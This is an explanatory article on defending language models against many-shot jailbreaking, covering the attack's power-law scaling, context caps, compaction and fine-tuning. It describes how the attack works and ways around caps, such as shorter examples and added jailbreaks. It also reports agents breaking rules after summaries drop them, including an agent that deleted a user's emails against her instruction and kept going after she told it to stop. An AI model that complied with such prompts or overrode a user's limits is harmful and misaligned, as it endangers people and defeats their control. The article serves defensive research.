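# Mitigating long-context jailbreaks: capping context length, fine-tuning, and prompt-level interventions

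## How a long prompt weakens a model's refusals

A long-context jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a language model's safety training through its length. The best-studied kind is many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant answers harmful requests, then adds the real request. Even if the model would refuse that request when asked alone, it becomes more likely to answer as the number of invented exchanges grows. Developers have three main kinds of mitigation: capping the length of text the model accepts, fine-tuning the model to refuse such prompts, and prompt-level interventions, which change or check the prompt before the model answers.

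The attack depends on a language model's context window, which has grown very quickly. The window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. It is measured in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post for general readers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the window was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By the time of the post, in April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

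Models learn to refuse late in training. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on rewards (reinforcement learning). Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model stores what it learns from this training in its weights, the internal numbers that stay fixed while people use it.

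A model can also learn a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Someone who pastes in forty labelled customer complaints, then a forty-first without a label, will usually get back a label in the same style. Each labelled complaint is an example, or "shot". Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, went from a few shots to hundreds or thousands and found significant gains in performance, so long lists of examples are useful to ordinary users. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic describes as a special case of in-context learning, uses the same ability to get the model to continue a harmful pattern.

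### The experiments on Claude 2.0

Most of what researchers know about the attack comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study presented at the NeurIPS conference. Earlier work had tried the idea with a handful of examples in short prompts. The new study used hundreds, mostly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and ran three kinds of test. The first used requests that break the large developers' usage policies. The second used yes/no questions that probe for malign personality traits such as psychopathy. The third used innocent questions, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with an insult. A classifier judged the answers, and the attack success rate is the share it counted as successful jailbreaks.

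On the policy-breaking requests the attack did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. "Consistently" needs some care. Anil and colleagues give the success rates up to 205 shots in an appendix, by category of request:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
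| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

So at 205 shots the model still withheld a harmful answer in somewhere between a quarter and three fifths of cases, depending on the category. What worried the researchers more was the direction. They went up to prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau in the harmful response rate. (The discrimination column does gain only three points over its last step, so the claim fits some categories better than others.)

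Refusals broke down after fewer shots in the other two tests. Claude 2.0 answered with insults more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time at 256. On the personality questions, all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) came close to 100% with enough shots. A one-word answer to a personality question is much less serious than usable help with a weapon, so the rates in the table are a better guide to the danger.

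Newer models have since replaced all five of these. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, ran many-shot attacks on undefended models from 2024 and 2025. At 256 shots, the attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Smaller open models were more vulnerable. The success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, and the rate on Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% at 64 shots. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of the 2024 study, which used different requests and a different judge. Larger models do seem to have become harder to jailbreak with harmful examples, while still complying more often as the number of examples grows.

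### The power law

The success rate is zero at both 2 and 4 shots, even if the model has already become somewhat more likely to comply. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer after the prompt. A lower NLL for a harmful answer means a stronger attack, and an answer that the model is certain to give has an NLL of 0. For a one-word answer, an NLL of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2%, and an NLL of 0.5 to about 61%. Longer answers have much higher NLLs because the values for all their tokens add up.

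Averaged over many requests, the NLL fell with the number of shots along a simple curve:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and C sets the height at which the curve starts. When K is zero, C is the NLL after one shot. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as shots accumulate, and K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows without limit. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept log C and slope −α, which is why researchers refer to the attack's intercept and its exponent or slope.

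The formula doesn't work at zero shots, where n^(−α) has no finite value. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a variant that stays finite there and fits small numbers of shots better. The simple form is enough for analysing defences.

Suppose that an attack counts as successful once the NLL has fallen to some threshold L. With K = 0, the number of shots n* at which this happens follows in two steps. Setting C·n^(−α) equal to L gives n^α = C/L, and taking the root gives

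n* = (C/L)^(1/α)

The following numbers are invented, to show how the formula behaves:

| | C | α | L | Shots needed (n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Intercept doubled | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Intercept halved | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Exponent halved | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4,096 |

Doubling the intercept C makes a harmful answer far less likely at the start. In the one-word case, the probability after a single shot drops from about 2% to about 0.03%, so tests with short prompts would show a great improvement. But the curve still falls at the same rate, and an attacker with room for four times as many examples can reach the same probability as before.

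Delaying the attack's success can be useful. If n*, the number of examples the attack needs, is larger than the number that fit in the context window, the attack should fail under the power law. Anil and colleagues grant that this might suffice for deployed models with a bounded context. They doubt that it will last, because an attacker can combine the long prompt with other jailbreaking techniques that lower the intercept, C. In the invented example, halving C reduces the requirement from 64 shots to 16. Context windows also grew from 4,000 tokens in early 2023 to a million in 2024, a 250-fold increase that would offset several doublings of C at this exponent.

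The exponent behaves quite differently. Halving it multiplies the attacker's work by 64 in the example. At α = 0.05, with C and L as in the starting case, n* comes to about 10^18 shots, which no context window will hold. At α = 0 the number of shots drops out of the formula altogether, and a harmful answer stays as unlikely after a thousand examples as it was after one. (It still has to be unlikely to begin with. A flat curve that starts below the threshold protects nobody.)

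A high floor has the same effect. With K above zero, the formula becomes n* = (C/(L − K))^(1/α), which has a solution only if K is smaller than L. In the starting case, a K of 0.25 raises the requirement from 64 shots to 256, and a K of 0.49 raises it to 160,000. With a K of 0.5 or more, the curve never reaches the threshold. This is why Anil and colleagues say an effective solution must reduce the exponent or increase K. The fine-tuning they tried did neither and only raised the intercept.

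The law describes curves measured over at most a few hundred shots. Data of that length cannot easily show whether the curves' floor is zero or just low, so statements about "arbitrarily long" prompts are extrapolations. The exponent also varies between models. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones tended to have larger exponents and need fewer examples. In the invented table, this corresponds to moving from the last row (4,096 shots) towards the first (64 shots). This trend runs against the usual hope that a more capable model will also be easier to make safe.

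### Why more examples have this effect

The most important clue to the mechanism comes from harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues gave Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six question sets, including LogiQA (logic), TriviaQA (trivia) and CommonsenseQA. On these tasks too, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right answers fell as a power law in the number of examples.

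If the same mechanism inside the model produces both curves, a mitigation that flattens the harmful one is liable to flatten the useful one too. The model would stop picking up the attacker's pattern, but it would also stop picking up the pattern in the forty customer complaints. To avoid this, a mitigation would have to suppress in-context learning only for harmful patterns, which the model would have to recognize in prompts designed by an attacker. It is uncertain whether the curves do share a mechanism. Power laws are common in the study of language models, so the curves could have the same shape for different reasons. Anil and colleagues report "some evidence" of a shared mechanism and keep their conclusion conditional. The effect of model size gives the idea some support, since larger models tend to be better at in-context learning and also took fewer shots to jailbreak.

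Anil and colleagues offer a toy model of attention to explain why in-context learning follows a power law. Attention is the operation by which a language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the toy model, the early layers gather the content of each shot onto that shot's last token. In a middle layer, a single attention head attends equally to all n of these last tokens and writes their average onto the final question. The later layers work out the answer using only the question and this average.

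Each shot contributes a typical value plus some noise, and the average over n shots differs from the typical value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. When the probability of a harmful answer is expanded around the typical value, the first-order term vanishes on average because deviations in opposite directions cancel. The second-order term depends on the squared deviation, which shrinks as 1/n, so the expected success rate approaches its limit along a power law with α = 1. The appendix describes a second source of the same law: the head also attends to the marker that opens the text, and the share of attention on this marker shrinks roughly as 1/n.

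The toy model shows how simple averaging can produce a power law, and nothing in it is specific to harm. Its limitation is that it always yields an exponent of 1, whereas the measured exponents vary with model size. The researchers left testing such mechanisms in real models to future work.

Chen and colleagues (May 2026) propose instead that the prompt acts as a temporary fine-tuning. They first placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then projected these states onto two dimensions chosen beforehand to separate harmful from harmless requests. With one example, the states lay among those of harmful requests, where the model refuses. They moved further towards the harmless ones with each doubling, and at 16 examples they formed a separate cluster on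 the harmless side.

To explain the drift, the paper uses an earlier result on in-context learning that each token of the context acts on part of the network like a small change to its weights. If so, reading N harmful examples resembles training on them, except that the effect disappears when the prompt ends. The paper sets the model's internal state under attack equal to the state it would have after one small gradient step (a single training update) on the N examples. Expanding this expression to first order gives a shift of the internal state in the direction in which harmful fine-tuning would push it.

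This expansion does not prove the equivalence, although the paper says at one point that it does. The conclusion and limitations section call the view an approximation. The expansion holds only if the step is small and the network behaves smoothly around it. The derivation also assumes that the prompt acts like a gradient step, so it cannot establish that it does. As written, the formula averages over the N examples, so it gives the shift a direction but does not make it grow with N unless the step size grows too. The evidence for that growth comes from measurements on two small models with at most 16 shots. Still, viewing the prompt as a gradient step led the team to a defence that adds a single example of a refusal to the prompt.

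*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a statistical account that focuses less on the network's parts and more on what safety training leaves behind. It treats the language model as a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior probability for each kind of text it might be reading and updates those probabilities with every example. In the simplest version, with two kinds of text, the odds in favour of the harmful kind after n shots are the prior odds multiplied by r^n, where r measures how much better an average shot fits the harmful kind than the other. In tests on small models trained on synthetic data, a law of this form fitted the curves about as well as the power law of Anil and colleagues, and predicted the later part of a curve from its first 5% somewhat better.

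Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the aligned version and found that alignment training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made the behaviour harder to learn in context. Suppose, for example, that every shot doubles the odds of harmful behaviour. If safety training cuts the prior odds by a factor of a thousand, an attacker needs only about ten more shots to make up the difference. This agrees with the finding about intercepts and exponents, which another group reached by a different method. Anil and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) which implies that, if models really do Bayesian inference over their context, a long enough prompt exists to bring out any behaviour a model is capable of.

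The three accounts (an average over examples, a small step of training, and a shift in the odds) may well describe one process at different levels, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them. In all three, the model can still produce the harmful answer after safety training, and the examples in the prompt weaken whatever stops it from doing so.

All of them also concern prompts full of harmful examples, but *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that long harmless text can lower refusal rates too, in several models. That effect is less regular. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of models working as agents, found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew, and rose for some models.

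### What a mitigation has to achieve

Any mitigation has to keep both the attack success rate and the model's loss of usefulness low, but lowering one tends to raise the other.

Attack success is usually measured by the attack success rate, and sometimes by the NLL. The rate depends on the judge. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals, while Chen and colleagues used a guard model, which classifies text as harmful or harmless, and note that such judges produce both false positives and false negatives. The rate depends even more on the length of the test prompts. At 8 shots, the attack success rate against Claude 2.0 was below 2% in all four categories of policy-breaking requests, even though the model had no special defence. Testing a mitigation only on prompts of that length therefore gives almost no evidence that it works, so a good evaluation reports success rates across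 the full range of prompt lengths.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the best-known way a model loses usefulness. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* traces it to the harmful queries in the training data. These queries also contain harmless phrases, which the model learns to associate with refusing, so it refuses harmless requests that share them. The loss can be large. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two safety-tuned variants of it. Both variants scored 100% on the plainest of the safety tests, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 1.6%.

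The other losses are easier to overlook, because few safety evaluations include them. In-context learning may suffer, for the reasons above, so evaluators have to check that the model still improves when a user supplies fifty benign examples. Conversation may suffer if the model becomes stiff or suspicious, or if it attends less to what the user said twenty turns earlier. Long context windows were built for long-document work, such as summarising a book or finding a bug in a large codebase, and this work may suffer too because it needs the same long context that the attack does.

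## Capping the length of the context

A context cap is a limit on input length that a developer sets below what the model could process. It works against many-shot jailbreaking by leaving too little room for the examples the attack relies on. If a model starts to give harmful answers after about 64 examples and the cap leaves room for only 30, the attack should fail. The developer does not need to retrain the model or recognise the prompt as an attack.

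In their post for general readers, Anil and colleagues called limiting the context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but said they would prefer a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. In the paper, they gave the idea one sentence, calling it undesirable because it makes the model less useful. They did not test a cap, so the case for one rests on their scaling curves, which show few harmful answers when the prompt contains few examples. The strength of that case depends on how short the input has to be and how much ordinary work needs longer inputs.

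### Forms of cap

The simplest cap is a hard token limit, where the software rejects any input that is too long. The limit has to cover the whole context, including earlier turns and pasted documents. If it applies only to each new message, a conversation can still grow until it fills the context window.

A developer can also set different limits for different users or products. The standard attack needs API access because, as Anil and colleagues point out, chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users insert invented turns into the conversation history. A company could therefore reserve the full context window for vetted API customers. Its chat product would still need some limit, because variants of the attack that present the dialogue in other formats also work.

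Some products limit the number of turns in a conversation. This shortens real conversations but does little against a many-shot prompt, which can fit hundreds of invented exchanges into a single message that counts as one turn.

Software can also cap the context without the user noticing, by dropping the oldest text when the context grows too long. In a many-shot prompt, this removes the earliest examples and keeps as many of those nearest the real request as the cap allows. Developers of agents (models that carry out long tasks by running programs and reading the results) often drop text more selectively. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent program output and replaces older output with a short placeholder.

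The software can also summarise old text, a process called compaction. Most agent software does this when the context reaches about 90–95% of the window. It asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the history, and starts a fresh context from the summary and the developer's standing instructions. This can come too late to stop many-shot jailbreaking. In OpenCode, the open-source agent software that Salle and colleagues used, the length check comes after each of the model's turns, so the model will already have answered any many-shot prompt that fits in the window. Summarising the prompt first might break up the pattern, since a description of 200 exchanges no longer works as 200 examples, but this is a guess that would need testing.

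### How low a cap has to be

To choose a cap, a developer has to convert shots into tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, estimated that about 256 shots would take about 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens a shot. But shot length varies widely. In their experiments, an 8,192-token window held 65 examples from one dataset, 49 from another and 28 from a third, so the average example was at most about 126, 167 or 293 tokens long. The examples in Anil and colleagues' Claude 2.0 study seem to have been longer still. Their prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens a shot if the longest held 205 examples, the largest number in their table of success rates.

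Applied to the invented cases that illustrated the power law, the two lengths give very different requirements:

| Invented case | Shots needed | Tokens at 125 a shot | Tokens at 340 a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept halved | 16 | 2,000 | 5,400 |
| Starting case | 64 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Intercept doubled | 256 | 32,000 | 87,000 |
| Exponent halved | 4,096 | 512,000 | 1.4 million |

In the starting case, a cap of 10,000 tokens would stop the attack if the examples were long but not if they were short. To be safe, the developer has to plan for short examples.

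The success rates measured on Claude 2.0 suggest an even lower cap. To keep every category of policy-breaking request below 2%, a developer would have to hold the attacker to about 8 examples, which means a cap of 1,000 tokens for short examples or 2,700 for long ones. A developer who could accept 6% could allow 16 examples, with a cap of between 2,000 and 5,400 tokens. (This assumes that short examples work as well as long ones, shot for shot, which the study did not test.)

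The 4,000-token windows of early 2023 amounted to a cap of about this size. Anil and colleagues conclude that the usual safety training is enough against the short version of the attack but fails with long windows. That fits their remark that a limit would "entirely" prevent the attack, at least for requests that break usage policies. For milder misbehaviour, "entirely" is too strong. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Llama 2 70B can read at most 4,096 tokens but still came close to 100% on the personality questions, presumably because a yes/no question and its answer use few tokens.

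No single cap suits every model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues jailbroke Qwen2.5-7B 22.0% of the time with 32 examples, which would fit within a cap of 4,000 tokens at 125 tokens per example. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers only 10.7% of the time after 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens at the same rate. A cap strict enough for Qwen2.5-7B would take a lot of context away from users of Gemini 2.5 Flash for a much smaller gain in safety.

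The right cap can also fall as a developer's models get larger, since the larger Claude 2.0 models had larger exponents. In the invented cases, doubling the exponent from 0.25 to 0.5 shortens the attack from 512,000 tokens to 8,000. A developer who kept a small model's cap for a larger successor could leave the new model vulnerable, so developers have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

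### Ways around a cap

The simplest way around a cap is to use shorter examples. A 32,000-token context fits about 94 examples of 340 tokens each, or 256 examples of 125 tokens each.

An attacker can also combine the long prompt with another jailbreak. When Anil and colleagues added an unrelated technique to their examples, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. This weakens what is probably the best use of a cap, backing up safety training that can only delay the attack. Suppose the model in the starting case has a cap of 16,000 tokens, enough for 128 short examples. The attack needs 64, so it succeeds. If further training doubles the intercept, the attack needs 256 examples and no longer fits. But if a second jailbreak then halves the intercept, the attack needs only 64 examples and fits again.

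Other jailbreaks work in short prompts, so a cap does not stop them. Anil and colleagues also tried adding a string of text that they had optimised using access to models' internals. The string greatly increased the chance of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts.

### How long real prompts are

The caps that would stop the attack are tiny compared with what models now accept. Salle and colleagues list the windows of four leading models from early 2026:

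| Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,050,000 |

A context window of a million tokens can hold 8,000 examples of 125 tokens each. Capping the context at 8,000 tokens would leave users less than 1% of that window.

Most users may not need a long context window. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that the average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 by late 2025. Most of the growth came from programming. Requests to write, explain or debug code routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in every other category stayed fairly short. A cap of 8,000 tokens would therefore fit the average request but not a typical programming request. The average doesn't measure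 how much prompt lengths vary, though, and a user who mostly asks short questions still needs the long window when pasting in an occasional long contract.

A cap would hurt coding agents most. Each step an agent takes adds program output or file contents to the context, which the model rereads at the next step. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, measures the context length at the start of each step. For agents running on Claude, at least 83% of steps began with more than 32,000 tokens and at least 63% with more than 64,000. More than 33,000 of the recorded steps began with over 256,000. Long sessions contribute more steps than short ones, so the share of sessions that need this much context is probably smaller. Even so, a cap of 32,000 tokens would interrupt most of these agents' work. The models wrote little, a median of 252 tokens a step for Claude, so almost all of the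 length came from what they had to read.

### The limit on turns in Bing Chat

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited users of its Bing search engine's chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day to control the model's behaviour. Microsoft was testing the chatbot at the time, and users had been reporting odd and even disturbing replies, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. A turn was one question and one reply, and after the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic with an empty context.

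Microsoft's announcement *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The company expected a cap to inconvenience few users, because the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is weak support for this, because 50 messages make about 25 turns and the figure doesn't show how many conversations ran to 6 or 10 turns.

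Users asked for longer chats, and after four days, on 21 February, Microsoft raised the limit by one turn to 6 turns a session, and to 60 a day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). The concession was small, but it shows how soon users pressed for longer chats, even in a search tool where most people wanted a quick answer.

Microsoft limited turns more than a year before Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, so it was not defending against that attack. Anil and colleagues mention the Microsoft case in an appendix, as an example of a model's behaviour drifting over a long conversation. A limit on turns suits that problem fairly well, because the drift builds up through real exchanges.

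### What users gain from long inputs

People who defend caps can argue that a long window is worth less than it appears, because language models often use long inputs poorly. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on summarising agents' histories, notes that accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is present, and cites measured drops of 13.9% to 85%. A short input that contains the right passages may therefore produce a better answer than a long one that contains everything. Retrieval systems apply this idea by keeping documents outside the context, searching them for passages relevant to the question, and giving the model only those passages.

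Salle and colleagues tested a related question on long agent tasks. They had the software summarise an agent's history whenever it reached a set length, and varied that length from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The agents had to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs from their documentation and behaviour (ProgramBench), or fine-tune small language models (PostTrainBench). At 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models with usable results averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. At 380,000 tokens, the models averaged two or fewer.

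The setting made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early summarising on PaperBench, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results were too noisy to draw conclusions from. The tests were small, with three research papers, two programs and two runs for each setting, but they suggest that some recent models can do long tasks with well under half of their advertised window.

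The way the software shortens the history also affects performance, and the effect varies by model. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on PaperBench as it had with its own. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.16 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.18, less than half its score with its own summaries. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult later did not improve any model's score by more than the margin of error. A developer would have to test a summarising scheme on each model before relying on it.

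These results show that a cap of 160,000 tokens can do users little harm, but a cap that high would hardly hinder an attacker. At 125 tokens a shot, it leaves room for 1,280 shots, five times as many as in the largest attacks that Anil and colleagues ran. Even at 340 tokens a shot, it leaves room for about 470. The caps that might stop the attack are 5 to 80 times lower, and Salle and colleagues did not test any in that range.

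The tasks also suited summarising, because an agent that rebuilds a program keeps its work in files and can reread whatever the summary leaves out. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" for this reason, and contrast two results that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. An agent built on GPT-5 that summarised its context scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every line of the input.

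The same difference should apply to a cap with retrieval. A retrieval system only has to find one clause to give the notice period in a 300-page contract. But to identify which clauses contradict each other, it has to compare all of them, so searching for relevant passages can't narrow down the text.

Learning from many examples is another use of long inputs that is hard to replace with short ones. Agarwal and colleagues found gains from hundreds or thousands of examples, but a cap of 8,000 tokens allows only 64 examples of 125 tokens each, whether they are harmless or harmful.

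### Safety instructions that disappear

Dropping or summarising old text can also make a model less safe, because the lost text may include the rules. In the ProgramBench runs, the agent's first message contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues checked whether each summary still contained them. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Each summary was based on the one before, so a rule that dropped out did not come back. The average number of rules left out per summary varied widely between models, at 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

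The team also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users gave agents 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries kept 81% of these instructions. They lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions.

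None of this proves that agents break the rules they lose. In the ProgramBench runs with cheating, the cheating began before the first summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence. Chen gave agents a rule early in a session, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then filled the context with harmless work and finally asked for something the rule forbade. With the rule still in the context, none of the seven models broke it. After one summary, they broke it in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

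Length alone does not seem to explain the change. GLM-5.1 always obeyed the rule when it had the full 5,900-token context. When Chen gave it a summary that left out the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of cases, and when he added the rule to the same summary, the rate returned to zero. However, he deliberately used very short summaries. The average violation rate was only 7% with a 300-word limit and rose to 28% as he tightened the limit to 15 words.

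A case from February 2026 looks like the same failure outside the laboratory. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identified as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. The agent started deleting emails anyway, and continued while she messaged it to stop. By her own account, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She had some doubts about this explanation. She had earlier deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed something.

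Attackers can also exploit summarising. Chen showed that someone who controls only the material an agent reads can get the summary to leave out a rule. An optimised version of the attack worked on every model tested. In one model that had resisted a simpler version, violations rose from 0% to 65%. A developer who summarises context to defend against long prompts may therefore open a new line of attack.

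One remedy is to keep the rules out of the text that the software shortens. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and the software left that message intact. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, and by 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory. Copying the rule back in after every summary reduced violations to zero in the main experiment and took only about 47 tokens. The danger is greatest for rules that exist only in the context. Summaries raised violations by 50 points for rules particular to one organisation, but by only 6 for actions that models tend to refuse because of their training, such as deleting a live database.

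## Fine-tuning a model to refuse many-shot prompts

Developers can fine-tune a model against many-shot jailbreaking by training it to give harmless answers to many such prompts. This approach is attractive because users keep the whole context window, and because the refusal is stored in the model's weights, so cutting or summarising the context cannot remove it. Anil and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models of the Claude 2.0 generation, using both supervised and reinforcement learning, and found no lasting protection. The training made harmful answers less likely at the start (a higher intercept), but each added example still made them more likely at about the same rate (an unchanged exponent).

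### More of the usual training

The easiest fix would be to do more of the safety training that developers already do. To see whether this would help, Anil and colleagues measured the attack's power law during ordinary training. They measured it at five points between 10% and 100% of the way through supervised fine-tuning, using innocent questions that the attack tries to make the model answer with insults. For reinforcement learning, they used the same questions at five points between 20% and 80%, and requests for deceptive content at three points between 30% and 100%.

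On log-log axes, the line for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers moved up as training went on, but it did not get flatter. (One caption has the intercept decreasing. This must be a slip, because the same sentence describes harmful answers becoming less likely, which means a higher NLL.) The researchers concluded that scaling up ordinary training would not stop the attack at every context length. The finished Claude 2.0 had gone through this kind of training and was still vulnerable to long prompts, which supports their conclusion.

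The intercept rose sharply during reinforcement learning, and the team checked whether the rise was an artefact. Reinforcement learning can change how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, much like changing the "temperature" setting, which controls how varied outputs are. If the model only becomes more confident in its most likely wording, the NLL of most other text rises, whether or not that text is harmful, and the higher intercept would then be weak evidence about safety.

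To test whether temperature could explain the intercept's rise during reinforcement learning, Anil and colleagues measured Claude 2.0 on the insult questions at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. Higher temperatures lowered the intercept, with the lowest value at 1.3, but the drop was small compared with the rise, so temperature seems to explain only a small part of it.

### Supervised training on attack prompts

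Ordinary training contains few prompts that look like a many-shot attack, so the next step was to add some. Anil and colleagues built a set of prompts with 1 to 10 examples each. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. In half the combinations, the example answers were harmful, so the model had to break the pattern in the prompt to give the right answer. Half the combinations ended in a harmless question, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

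The harmless answers came from existing datasets that Anthropic used to train its models to be helpful and harmless. The team generated the harmful answers with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no harmlessness training.

The researchers then tested the model on prompts with 1 to 30 examples, up to three times as many as in training. They used four pairings of question and answer. In each test, the final question and the answer whose NLL they measured were of the same kind as the examples:

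| Examples in the prompt | What the NLL measures | Effect of training on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions, harmless answers | A harmless answer to a harmless question | Becomes flat |
| Harmful questions, harmless answers | A harmless answer to a harmful question | Becomes flat |
| Harmless questions, harmful answers | A harmful answer to a harmless question | Starts higher, falls about as fast |
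| Harmful questions, harmful answers | A harmful answer to a harmful question | Starts higher, falls about as fast |

The last row is the standard attack. The third row covers cases such as an insulting reply to an innocent question. In both, training raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged.

The team measured the curves before training and at four checkpoints, labeled at about 134, 268, 536 and 1,073 million. The main text gives the unit as "rl steps", but tokens make much more sense because this run was supervised and the appendix uses tokens. At 125 to 340 tokens per exchange, a billion tokens would fill roughly 290,000 to 780,000 prompts with ten examples each, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the result.

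The gap between 10 examples in training and 30 in testing doesn't fully explain the result either. If the model had learned to resist only prompts of up to 10 examples, its curve should have been flat up to that length and then fallen. Anil and colleagues instead describe a power law with a higher intercept and much the same exponent, so added examples seem to have helped the attacker even at the lengths used in training. Training on prompts with hundreds of examples might have produced a different result, but they did not report trying it.

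These curves do not show how often an attack would succeed against the fine-tuned model. The NLL, which was in the hundreds for the standard attack, measures how likely the model is to produce one particular text, but a model can give the same harmful help in many different wordings. Anil and colleagues reported attack success rates for Claude 2.0 without this fine-tuning, but only NLL curves for the models they trained on attack prompts.

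### Reinforcement learning on attack prompts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives scores from a preference model trained on judgements about which answers are better. This could be a better way to teach the model to resist the attack, because it gets a low score whenever it complies.

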